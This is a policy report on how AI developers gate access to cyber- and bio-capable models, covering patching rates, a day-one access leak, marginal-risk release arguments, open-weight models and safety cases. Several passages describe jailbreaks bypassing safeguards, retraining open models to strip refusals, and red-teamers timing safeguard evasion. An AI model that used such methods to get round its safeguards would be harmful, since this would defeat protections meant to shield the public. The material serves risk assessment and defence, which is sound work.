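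Anthropic requires people in its programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. However, organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos may use the programme with no retention. This leaves a gap in after-the-fact monitoring of some of the users subject to the fewest safeguards, which Anthropic plans to close with the system that stores data in the customer's own cloud account. OpenAI's approvals don't include zero retention, and customers who have it must set up a separate form of safety processing to use OpenAI's newest cyber model.

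OpenAI used the same structure to stage access to Astra. On September 1 it said that a small group of testers would get Astra for advanced cyber work first, and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. By late November, this wider access had arrived only in part. Blue users still had standard safeguards on Astra unless their organisation also had Red approval, and for GPT-6.2 Astra the request itself also had to go through Daybreak Red.

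Google received Mythos Preview as a Glasswing partner, and its own safety framework provides for releases to trusted testers.

### Slower progress in biology

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join an access programme within weeks. Eleven weeks later, on August 27, it announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was building with the US government. By November, life scientists could apply for access to the newest Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI has a similar programme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the factors OpenAI considers.

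Vetting is less reliable in biology. A penetration tester can often show that a system's owner has authorised a test, but a virologist has no equivalent way to show what an experiment is for. Credentials are also weaker evidence of good intentions when trained scientists are among the people a developer worries about, as they were in the cases that Anthropic said it had blocked in September. Checking the laboratory as well as the person helps, because an institution with its own biosafety review has some control over what its staff do with the model's answers.

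The argument for early access also differs between software and biology. A software company can use early access to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. A biologist may use it to develop a useful treatment, but can't immunize people against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. The main benefit of access in biology is faster research, which doesn't depend on the researcher getting the model before an attacker does.

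### Whether defenders get a real head start

In cybersecurity, the argument for giving vetted users wider access depends on defenders getting the model before attackers do. Defenders can then repair flaws, so an attacker who gets a similar model later will find less to exploit. This works only if defenders repair the flaws before their head start ends and the model does not leak in the meantime.

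There is fairly good evidence that chosen defenders got access first. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April, two months before the public could use Fable 5, and the public version came with safeguards. But they were a very small share of the organisations that need protection. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reported that Glasswing had about 200 members by June, which is at most 1 in 500 of that number. This comparison understates the programme's reach, because one repair to Linux or Firefox protects everybody who installs it, but such repairs don't help a water company whose control software nobody in the programme maintains.

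The length of the head start is also uncertain. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. On September 1, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI found that Astra could break into hardened systems. Astra also had safeguards, so its arrival didn't end the head start over criminals, but it suggests that one company's lead may last only months. Criminals can also do harm with weaker tools, as OpenAI pointed out in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026).

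### How quickly defenders can patch

Repair is the weakest part of the argument. In *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published on May 22, Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The results for serious flaws in those projects show how much of the work comes after discovery:

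| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects, by May 22 |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate | 6,202 |
| Expected to be confirmed, based on a checked sample | Nearly 3,900 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 2% of those it expected to confirm. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and put the share patched at 6% (97 of 1,596).

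Anthropic gave reasonable explanations for part of this. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and most of the reports were much newer than that. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a volunteer working on one at a time would fix only 13 in six months, and users would still have to install the patches.

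Organisations that own their code can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using the public Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Early access is therefore most useful to companies with engineers ready to act on the results. A project that depends on two volunteers may benefit more from money or finished patches than from learning about more flaws.

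Later figures are harder to interpret. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and reported that the entries didn't add up to the 421 repairs Anthropic claimed. For example, the ledger listed 70 flaws from a standard public catalogue in one part and 82 in another. If Anthropic's claim is right and covers the same kind of findings, repairs had roughly quadrupled since May. That would be real progress, but the total would still be small compared with the number of flaws found.

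In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic's refusal to release details amounted to "trust us". Anthropic withholds details because attackers could use them before a patch is ready. In some cases it has published a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the withheld description of a flaw, so that people can later check that it hasn't altered the description. The hash can show that Anthropic knew about the flaw on a given date, but outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw was until Anthropic releases the description.

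On the public evidence, defenders found far more flaws in the first months than they could repair. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations expected attackers using AI to outpace patching in the near term. Giving everyone access sooner would have made the unpatched flaws easier for attackers to find, so the slow repairs don't justify it. They suggest that a developer should judge whether defenders have had a long enough head start by how many repairs users have installed, rather than by a fixed number of months.

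### The leak on the first day

Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Tech Brew (2026) notes that the group had access before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

The Next Web reported that Anthropic was investigating access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the access had spread further. If that is right, the group had not taken the model's weights, and Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. But Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests that its own monitoring may not have caught the group first. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), describes Glasswing as limiting misuse by keeping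 the model in secure partner and vendor environments, but this protection failed in a vendor environment.

Leaks become more likely as a programme grows. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. A developer that wants to reach hundreds of thousands of defenders therefore has to assume some accounts will leak, and has to limit what each one can do.

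### Stolen and misused accounts

Some of the newer rules make it harder for outsiders to use a vetted user's access. Anthropic caps the number of users in its two higher tiers and requires organisations in those tiers to use phishing-resistant logins. In its lowest tier, access keys expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one, and from December 15 that tier will stop accepting such keys. OpenAI accepts requests to its newest cyber model only from approved network addresses.

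These measures are better at stopping a thief than a dishonest employee. Many also rely on an organisation's own statement that it has the necessary controls. The caps help because 25 named people are easier to monitor than a whole company.

A developer can also share a model's results without giving people direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which Mythos 5 works in the background and the customer receives only a patch or an alert, and can't ask for an exploit. Someone who stole a customer's account could still scan stolen code for flaws, but would get much less than from an open conversation with the model. This approach seems the safest way to reach many defenders, though it doesn't help researchers whose work doesn't fit a ready-made product.

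### Large firms, small firms and other countries

Critics also object that trusted access favours organisations that are already powerful. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly large American companies. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, published in April, argued against limiting such models to a few partners and proposed reaching small hospitals, schools and water utilities through security firms. OpenAI later set up a partner programme that lets security firms use its restricted models for clients. But by November it kept its strongest tier for approved organisations and required a further approval for its newest cyber model. The two companies' programmes now look more similar than their arguments did in April.

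Anthropic also lets individual researchers and open-source maintainers apply for its lowest tier, and aims to decide within two days. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Small testing firms can apply for the middle tier, but those without a recognised accreditation or similar proof need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. People working alone can't apply for that tier, however skilled they are. These rules are a sensible way to keep out criminals using companies they have just made up, but they also exclude some honest newcomers.

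Unequal access between countries is harder to justify on security grounds. When Mythos 5.1 launched after the June suspension, only a set of US organisations could use it, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include international partners. Foreign users benefit from repairs to shared software such as Linux, but a foreign national health system could not use the model on its own code. Attackers can exploit flaws from any country, so restricting access by country leaves some defenders exposed.

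### Who decides who is trustworthy

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A bank with access can repair its systems before a competitor without it, so the developer's choice affects competition as well as security. The developer may also want to sell its other products to the same companies. OpenAI says a purchase doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it also decides the new applications. It can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

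Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, agree that access should narrow as a model becomes more capable, but want regulators to administer the access tiers. They suggest national AI safety institutes or an international standards body define each tier and the evidence it requires. This would reduce the developer's conflict of interest and could give applicants the same rules at every company.

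Government control has drawbacks too. The US government already helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier, and it may treat foreign applicants differently than an international body would. A regulator would probably also be slower, and defenders may have only months. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over the wider work of Project Glasswing. Until such a body exists, developers could let outsiders review rejected applications and publish approval rates by country and size of organisation. Small firms and foreign applicants could then see whether developers reject them more often than other applicants.

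## Whether other developers' releases justify a lower bar

Blocking dangerous requests and vetting users achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model. A developer may therefore argue that once a rival has released something similar, a strict bar for its own model mostly burdens legitimate users. This is called the marginal-risk argument because the developer judges its release by the risk it adds to what already exists.

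### The argument and its premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm from releasing a model depends on what the model adds to the tools attackers already have.
2. Attackers can already get similar ability elsewhere.
3. Withholding or restricting the model would therefore prevent little harm.

There is a strong case for judging a single release by the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. Withholding a model doesn't stop an attack that somebody can carry out equally well with a rival's. Anthropic used this reasoning in June 2026, when it defended Fable 5 by showing that much weaker models could find the same software flaws.

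But how much risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an attacker succeeds 1 time in 1,000 with ordinary tools and no AI, 4 times with the best rival model and 5 times with Heron 3, the invented model from earlier. Heron 3 adds 1 success in 1,000 compared with the rival and 4 compared with no AI. Both figures are correct, but a developer that wants to release will prefer the smaller one.

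Now suppose Heron 3 is only as helpful as the rival, so that attackers succeed 4 times in 1,000 with either. Withdrawing either model alone would change nothing, but withdrawing both would cut the success rate to 1 in 1,000. The argument can therefore be sound for each company separately and still leave the public much worse off than an agreement or a law would.

Another weakness of the argument is that rivals' abilities partly depend on what the leading companies release. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz described the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, as "somewhat distilled", meaning that it was trained partly on other models' outputs. If a public release helps rivals catch up in this way, holding a model back also delays when similar abilities become available elsewhere.

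### Whether the other model is really similar

Similar scores on general benchmarks can be badly misleading about dangerous abilities, though companies and commentators often call two models similar on that basis. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) pointed out in *Beyond the Binary* that Anthropic had flagged Claude Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk while the Chinese company DeepSeek freely published R1, an open-weight model with better aggregate scores. They acknowledged that those benchmarks didn't match Anthropic's risk tests. On CVE-Bench, which tests the ability to exploit known software flaws, CAISI scored Opus 4 at 66.7 and the May 2025 version of R1 at only 36.0.

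The same thing happened in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of coding agents, by 65.7% to 58.2%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. But *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that Astra solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built. K3.1 Pro did not complete AISI's hardest network. A developer that wanted to cite K3.1 Pro as a reason to relax Astra's cyber safeguards would need to compare the two models' hacking ability, and that comparison would count against relaxing them.

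Attackers must also be able to use the similar ability. A rival's hosted model may be just as capable, but attackers have to get past its safeguards. Another hosted model can therefore add risk even if it adds no new ability. Suppose three companies offer equally capable hosted models and, for each one, there is a 10% chance at any given time that attackers have a working jailbreak. If the chances are independent, attackers can use at least one of the three models 27% of the time, compared with 10% if there were only one.

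This objection mostly disappears when the rival is an open-weight model, because anyone can already run it without safeguards. The argument is therefore much stronger when a developer compares its model with an open one than with another company's protected product. Even then, convenience matters, and an open model that few people use may be a weak baseline. CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads from one major site as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss had at the same age.

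### How small additions accumulate

Suppose every developer follows the rule that a new model may raise an attacker's chance of success by at most 10% over the best model already available. If each release raises the chance by the full 10%, it will be 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases and almost 11 times after 25.

Developers already make comparisons that could form such a chain. Reflection, for example, tested how much its Beam model helped novices compared with Kimi K3. If the next developer compares its model with Beam, and later developers do the same with each new model, nobody may ever measure how much the models help novices in total. The fixed baselines in most capability thresholds guard against this, as long as developers don't excuse a large total because their own model adds little to it.

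### What the companies' rules allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most explicit clause. It applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
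- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

The condition about overall risk is the main limit on lowering the bar. Staying more protective than a rival is a very weak requirement if the rival has released open weights, since almost any safeguard on a hosted model is better than one that users can remove.

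A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't attach the three conditions to this step, so the committee could accept slightly weaker safeguards because of rivals' releases, and OpenAI might not regard this as an adjustment it had to announce.

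Meta used to ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. That standard included the marginal-risk argument, because a model didn't meet it if a rival's model could give the same help, however dangerous the help was. Meta now asks whether a model could "substantially contribute to" a threat, so a rival's release no longer justifies a lower bar at the High level. Uniquely enabling a threat is still one of the ways a model can reach the Critical level.

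Meta still chooses a "reference class" of comparable models from other companies, tests them and reports the results next to its own. It also considers other models' evaluations and incidents when it estimates residual risk. But when Meta decides which risks to cover, it compares a model with tools other than general-purpose AI, so rivals' releases can't remove a risk from its list.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separated the protections Anthropic plans to pursue "regardless of what others do" from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this division does not depend on a rival acting first, because Anthropic has already decided which protections it will not promise to adopt alone.

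### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to convince other companies and governments that models had reached dangerous levels. US federal politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, so the government action it had hoped for had not come. A single company would also find it very hard to put the strictest protections in place. As an example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against top-priority operations by the most capable states as "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies.

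Anthropic could have kept its policy's old structure and defined the higher standards to be easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the policy's intent, which seems right. Openly lowering a promise is better than keeping a demanding label on a weak standard, because outsiders can see what the company has stopped promising.

However, the RAND example shows only that Anthropic can't guarantee a certain level of security, not that it should go ahead with a model that needs it. The first version of the policy committed the company to pause in that situation. The usual defence of going ahead is that if a careful company stops, less careful ones will take the lead and the public will face the danger anyway. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to a whole company instead of one model. It has the same weakness, because several careful companies could each give this reason for not stopping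 even if all of them would prefer to stop together.

Critics of such clauses say they let the least careful developer set the bar. If one company may relax its safeguards to slightly above a careless rival's, the next company can relax its own to slightly above the first's. OpenAI says its requirement to stay more protective than a rival is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

Anthropic's design is somewhat less exposed to this, because its list of protections doesn't automatically shrink when a rival is careless. Anthropic also promises a public Risk Report every three to six months that describes the gaps between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry. But Anthropic can rewrite the list, and it describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as public targets that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

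The companies' conduct in autumn 2026 is mildly reassuring. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, even though Moonshot had published a strong open model between the two decisions. But both companies were ahead of Moonshot in cybersecurity, and a company with a lead loses less by holding back. Their restraint is weak evidence of how they would apply these clauses if a careless rival caught up or moved ahead.

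### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case because a developer can't rely on safeguards to make up for a dangerous ability. Users can retrain an open model, often cheaply, until it stops refusing harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues note that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it, and that standard tests often fail to detect this. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

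An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model helped with only 0.3% of direct requests for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With one simple jailbreak, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. Moonshot can't fix this in copies that people have already downloaded.

The two-step rule for release therefore nearly becomes a single step. If a model is past a capability threshold, a developer that wants to publish the weights must show either that the safeguards survive retraining or that the model adds little to what attackers already have. Meta says it will test open models against attackers who retrain them, and will itself train them on dangerous subjects to estimate the most they could do. Its example of an acceptable result on one test of biological weapons information is a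 safe response to at least 80% of ordinary requests and 40% of requests under typical attacks. Those figures would be low even for a hosted model, and they would be almost no evidence of how an open model would respond once a user had taken the time to retrain it.

### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI carried out the best-known test of this kind in 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. The company had already delayed the release once, citing safety. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as a hostile and well-equipped user might, and described their method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

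OpenAI trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model to solve hacking challenges as a coding agent. OpenAI then compared the altered models with other open models and with its own closed model, o3.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased the biological ability available to the public, but any increase was not substantial. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

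The comparison with o3 matters more because it doesn't depend on how careless other open developers had been. If even a deliberately dangerous version of the model falls short of the threshold, the safeguards hardly matter. The comparison with other open models is a marginal-risk argument, and increases of "slightly more" can accumulate across releases. The study also measured what OpenAI could achieve with 2025 training methods, and people will be able to apply better ones to the same weights for years.

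### How developers and governments assessed the 2026 releases

The UK and US government institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never reached the final stage, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest comparison models reached that stage on an average of 20 tasks. Testers had switched off the safeguards that protect the public versions of the comparison models. K3's safeguards were on, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

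This was reassuring, with some qualifications. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, noted that the overall estimate of K3's cyber ability was less certain than for other models because it came from this one benchmark. The security firm Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found K3 particularly effective at adapting public exploit techniques and turning partial access into a complete attack. Many criminals already work this way, so a model can be useful to them even if it cannot find new flaws in a browser.

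In August another Chinese developer, Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models that nearly match the leading ones in cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with these models, but its concern about Astra suggests the warning was sincere.

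Moonshot went further in October with K3.1 Pro. The company had found that the model's hacking ability grew steadily as general training continued, and traced this to security material scattered through the data. It removed that material from two stages of training and kept the ordinary coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights.

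To measure the effect, Moonshot gave each model the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and tested whether it could build a working exploit. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
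| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

This comparison is useful because few developers publish results with and without a safeguard. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Filtering data seems to offer real but modest protection, at least when the model still learns to write and debug complex software.

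According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot justified the release by saying the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier calls this argument serious but notes that outsiders can't check a comparison made on an internal test. The choice of comparison is also a problem because the public can use those closed models only with their safeguards on, so an attacker gains a lot from a slightly weaker open model.

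A better argument, based on Moonshot's figures, is that anyone could already download DeepSeek's model, which did better on the same test. But exploit writing is only one part of an attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks. By November, anyone with enough computing power could run a model that did about as well on these tests as one that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. On this evidence, K3.1 Pro did add to the capabilities that were openly available, even if Moonshot kept to its own rule.

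Under this rule, Moonshot may also publish a more capable open model each time a closed developer advances. If that model lacked effective safeguards, it could meet the condition in OpenAI's clause and give OpenAI a reason to relax its own protections. Both companies could follow their rules while the capabilities available to attackers kept growing.

Western companies also released large open models late in 2026. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of Large 4 in October, and Amazon published those of Ergo in December. Their safety policies have differed considerably. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating users' inputs, without further capability testing. Amazon has promised to "appropriately mitigate" risk, which is difficult to do for an open model if users can remove the mitigation.

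### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3. After testing K3.1 Pro, AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, which fits the five months between the release of Mythos 5 and the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights.

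The gap in ability can grow even if the gap in months stays the same. Mowshowitz, who guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall, remarked that "the months are denser now". AISI says that two closed models from spring 2026 made some of the largest jumps it had seen on long attacks, so a model six months behind may trail by much more in ability than it would have in 2024.

By these estimates, the claim that attackers can already get similar ability elsewhere is false for the newest closed models on the day of release and becomes roughly true about half a year later. Restricting such a model therefore delays misuse more than it prevents it. Suppose an ability would let criminals do $1.2 billion of extra damage a year once anyone could use it freely. A five-month delay would avoid about $500 million of that damage, and more if defenders repair their software in the meantime.

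The estimates also suggest that a developer may reasonably relax its restrictions on a task once an open model can do it, because blocking the task on a hosted model then mostly inconveniences legitimate users. Anthropic already applies this idea when it sorts searches for software flaws into high-risk and low-risk. The reasoning applies only to tasks on which somebody has tested the open model, and it doesn't extend from cybersecurity to biology, which none of these estimates cover.

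### Benefits of open weights and proposals for tiered release

The case for release also includes the benefits of open weights. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of AI safety research. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

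That argument is especially strong when trusted access is narrow. When only US organisations were allowed to use Mythos 5.1, a foreign health system could download K3.1 Pro instead, but criminals could download it on the same day.

The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models themselves and had to infer the value from related work, such as an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national output in the long run. Transparency is only partial, because a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data secret. Openness is also not purely a public service. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says companies that give away weights "still make money in a number of ways", for example by selling access to a hosted version.

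Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the choice between open and closed release with tiers of access. A developer would release a model only as openly as it can show is safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download its weights, much as the UK Biobank and other medical databases restrict access to sensitive data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without copying the weights.

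Sandbox access is much safer than letting vetted researchers download the weights. A developer can cut off a sandbox user, but if a researcher leaks downloaded weights, the model becomes permanently available to everyone. A developer that gives copies to 200 laboratories relies on the security of the least secure one. Downloads for vetted researchers therefore make sense mainly for models whose full release would be bad but tolerable.

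Developers can also release a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Two weeks is long enough to discover that a model is much more dangerous than expected, but it gives defenders little time to patch their software. A longer delay would help more, though the developer would lose some of the attention and customers that motivate an open release.

Better technical protection could eventually make some of these restrictions unnecessary. Researchers are working on safeguards that resist retraining and on "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Özcan and colleagues consider both promising but immature, and it isn't yet clear whether further training can recover unlearned knowledge. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

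## The written case for release and who can reject it

A developer's argument for release draws on comparisons with rival models, tests of what the model can do, and tests of how well the safeguards hold. Somebody has to judge from this evidence whether the model is safe enough. Outsiders can check that judgement only if the developer writes down its reasoning, and they need some authority over the release to reverse it.

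### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British military standard and describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't help an attacker much, and in a control case, that the model could help but safeguards prevent it from doing so. The developer needs only an inability case for a model below a capability threshold, but needs a control case for a model above one.

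Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a control case in full for an imaginary developer. It has five main parts:

- the threat: a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm;
- the claim: with its safeguards, the model adds less expected harm than a fixed limit;
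- the evidence: measurements of how long skilled testers need to get past the safeguards;
- the estimate: a calculation that turns those times into expected harm per year;
- the conditions for withdrawal: if the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer must fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

To gather the evidence, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps of an attack. Testers try to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each tester completes and how long this takes. The developer also grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the model's answer would be without safeguards).

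Bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer lets testers keep their accounts and adds a penalty to their recorded time whenever it would have banned them. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

The testers also need to be better at evading safeguards than the attackers they represent. Clymer and colleagues propose paying them large sums for success and barring them from holding shares in the company, since a shareholder might want the model to pass.

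### From testers' hours to expected harm

The calculation depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance of success for an attacker who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how attackers are distributed across t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The developer calculates R with and without the model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

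Safeguards affect this sum by using up an attacker's time. Suppose an attacker needs r answers from the model and could get Q a week without safeguards, so that getting them all would take r/Q weeks. If evading the safeguards takes another E(r) weeks, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) weeks to reach the same chance of success.

Heron 4 is another invented model. Each year 100 people attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. Ninety give up after 10 weeks, and ten persist for 50. The safeguards double the time needed to get any given amount of help from the model, so 50 weeks of work achieves what 25 weeks would have without them.

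| Situation | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 50 weeks | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Heron 4 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Heron 4 without safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 190 |
| Heron 4 with safeguards | 0 | 4 in 1,000 | 40 |

Heron 4 adds 180 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 30 with them. If the developer's limit is 50, the developer can release the model with the safeguards. They remove all the added risk from people who give up early, but only two-thirds of the added risk from those who persist.

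If somebody then publishes a universal jailbreak, the added risk will eventually return to 180, but not immediately, because attackers need weeks or months to use the model's help. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the limit after all the safeguards had failed, so a developer that acted within one month would have been in time. To notice the problem, their imaginary developer keeps testers working throughout the release. It also pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

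### Limits of the example

The one-month rule works only for slow attacks. Like any repair after release, it would come too late to stop a self-spreading exploit that took only a few days to build. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle such threats, which is a serious gap for the newest models.

The example also covers only novices following one route to harm. Its first claim is that the model can't push the risk above the limit in any other way, and the only evidence for this is expert assessment. A developer whose threat models include trained scientists would need a separate argument for them.

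Most of the numbers also rest on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that a developer could make every input so cautious that the result was a false alarm. But writing the calculation down makes disagreements easier to locate. Suppose an outside expert thinks that 30 people a year, instead of ten, would persist for 50 weeks. By that estimate, Heron 4 adds 90 expected deaths and fails. The developer and the expert can then argue about the number of persistent attackers, which is more useful than arguing about whether the safeguards are "robust".

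### What developers publish

Developers mostly publish the materials for a safety case but not the calculation that would connect them. Some of the evidence is in a system card, which accompanies a new model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which each cover several models.

| Part of the argument | Clymer and colleagues' example | What developers usually publish |
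|---|---|---|
| Threat | One type of attacker and one route to harm | Several threat models, with some details withheld |
| Claim | Added risk is below a stated number | Safeguards "robustly prevent" misuse, or should withstand several days of expert attack |
| Evidence | Time that testers need for each harmful request | Hours of attack, refusal rates, and jailbreaks found |
| Remaining risk | Expected harm per year | A verbal judgement |
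| Withdrawal | Restrict access if a fix takes more than a month | Plans for monitoring and repair, usually with no fixed point for withdrawal |

Risk Reports come closer to a safety case than system cards do. In one of the earlier reports, Anthropic's chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons describes the threat model, how people were using its models, what the models could do, and its protections, then gives an overall assessment of the risk. The report also has a section on how available highly effective universal jailbreaks were and how Anthropic had dealt with them.

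The most formal argument in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concerns misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) rather than misuse. Anthropic divides the argument into eight numbered claims, for example that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and adds a list of limitations and Claude's review of the assessment. The part on weapons has a looser structure, although misuse is the area for which researchers have published a worked example of such an argument.

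The conclusions are also given in words rather than numbers. When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from those words whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

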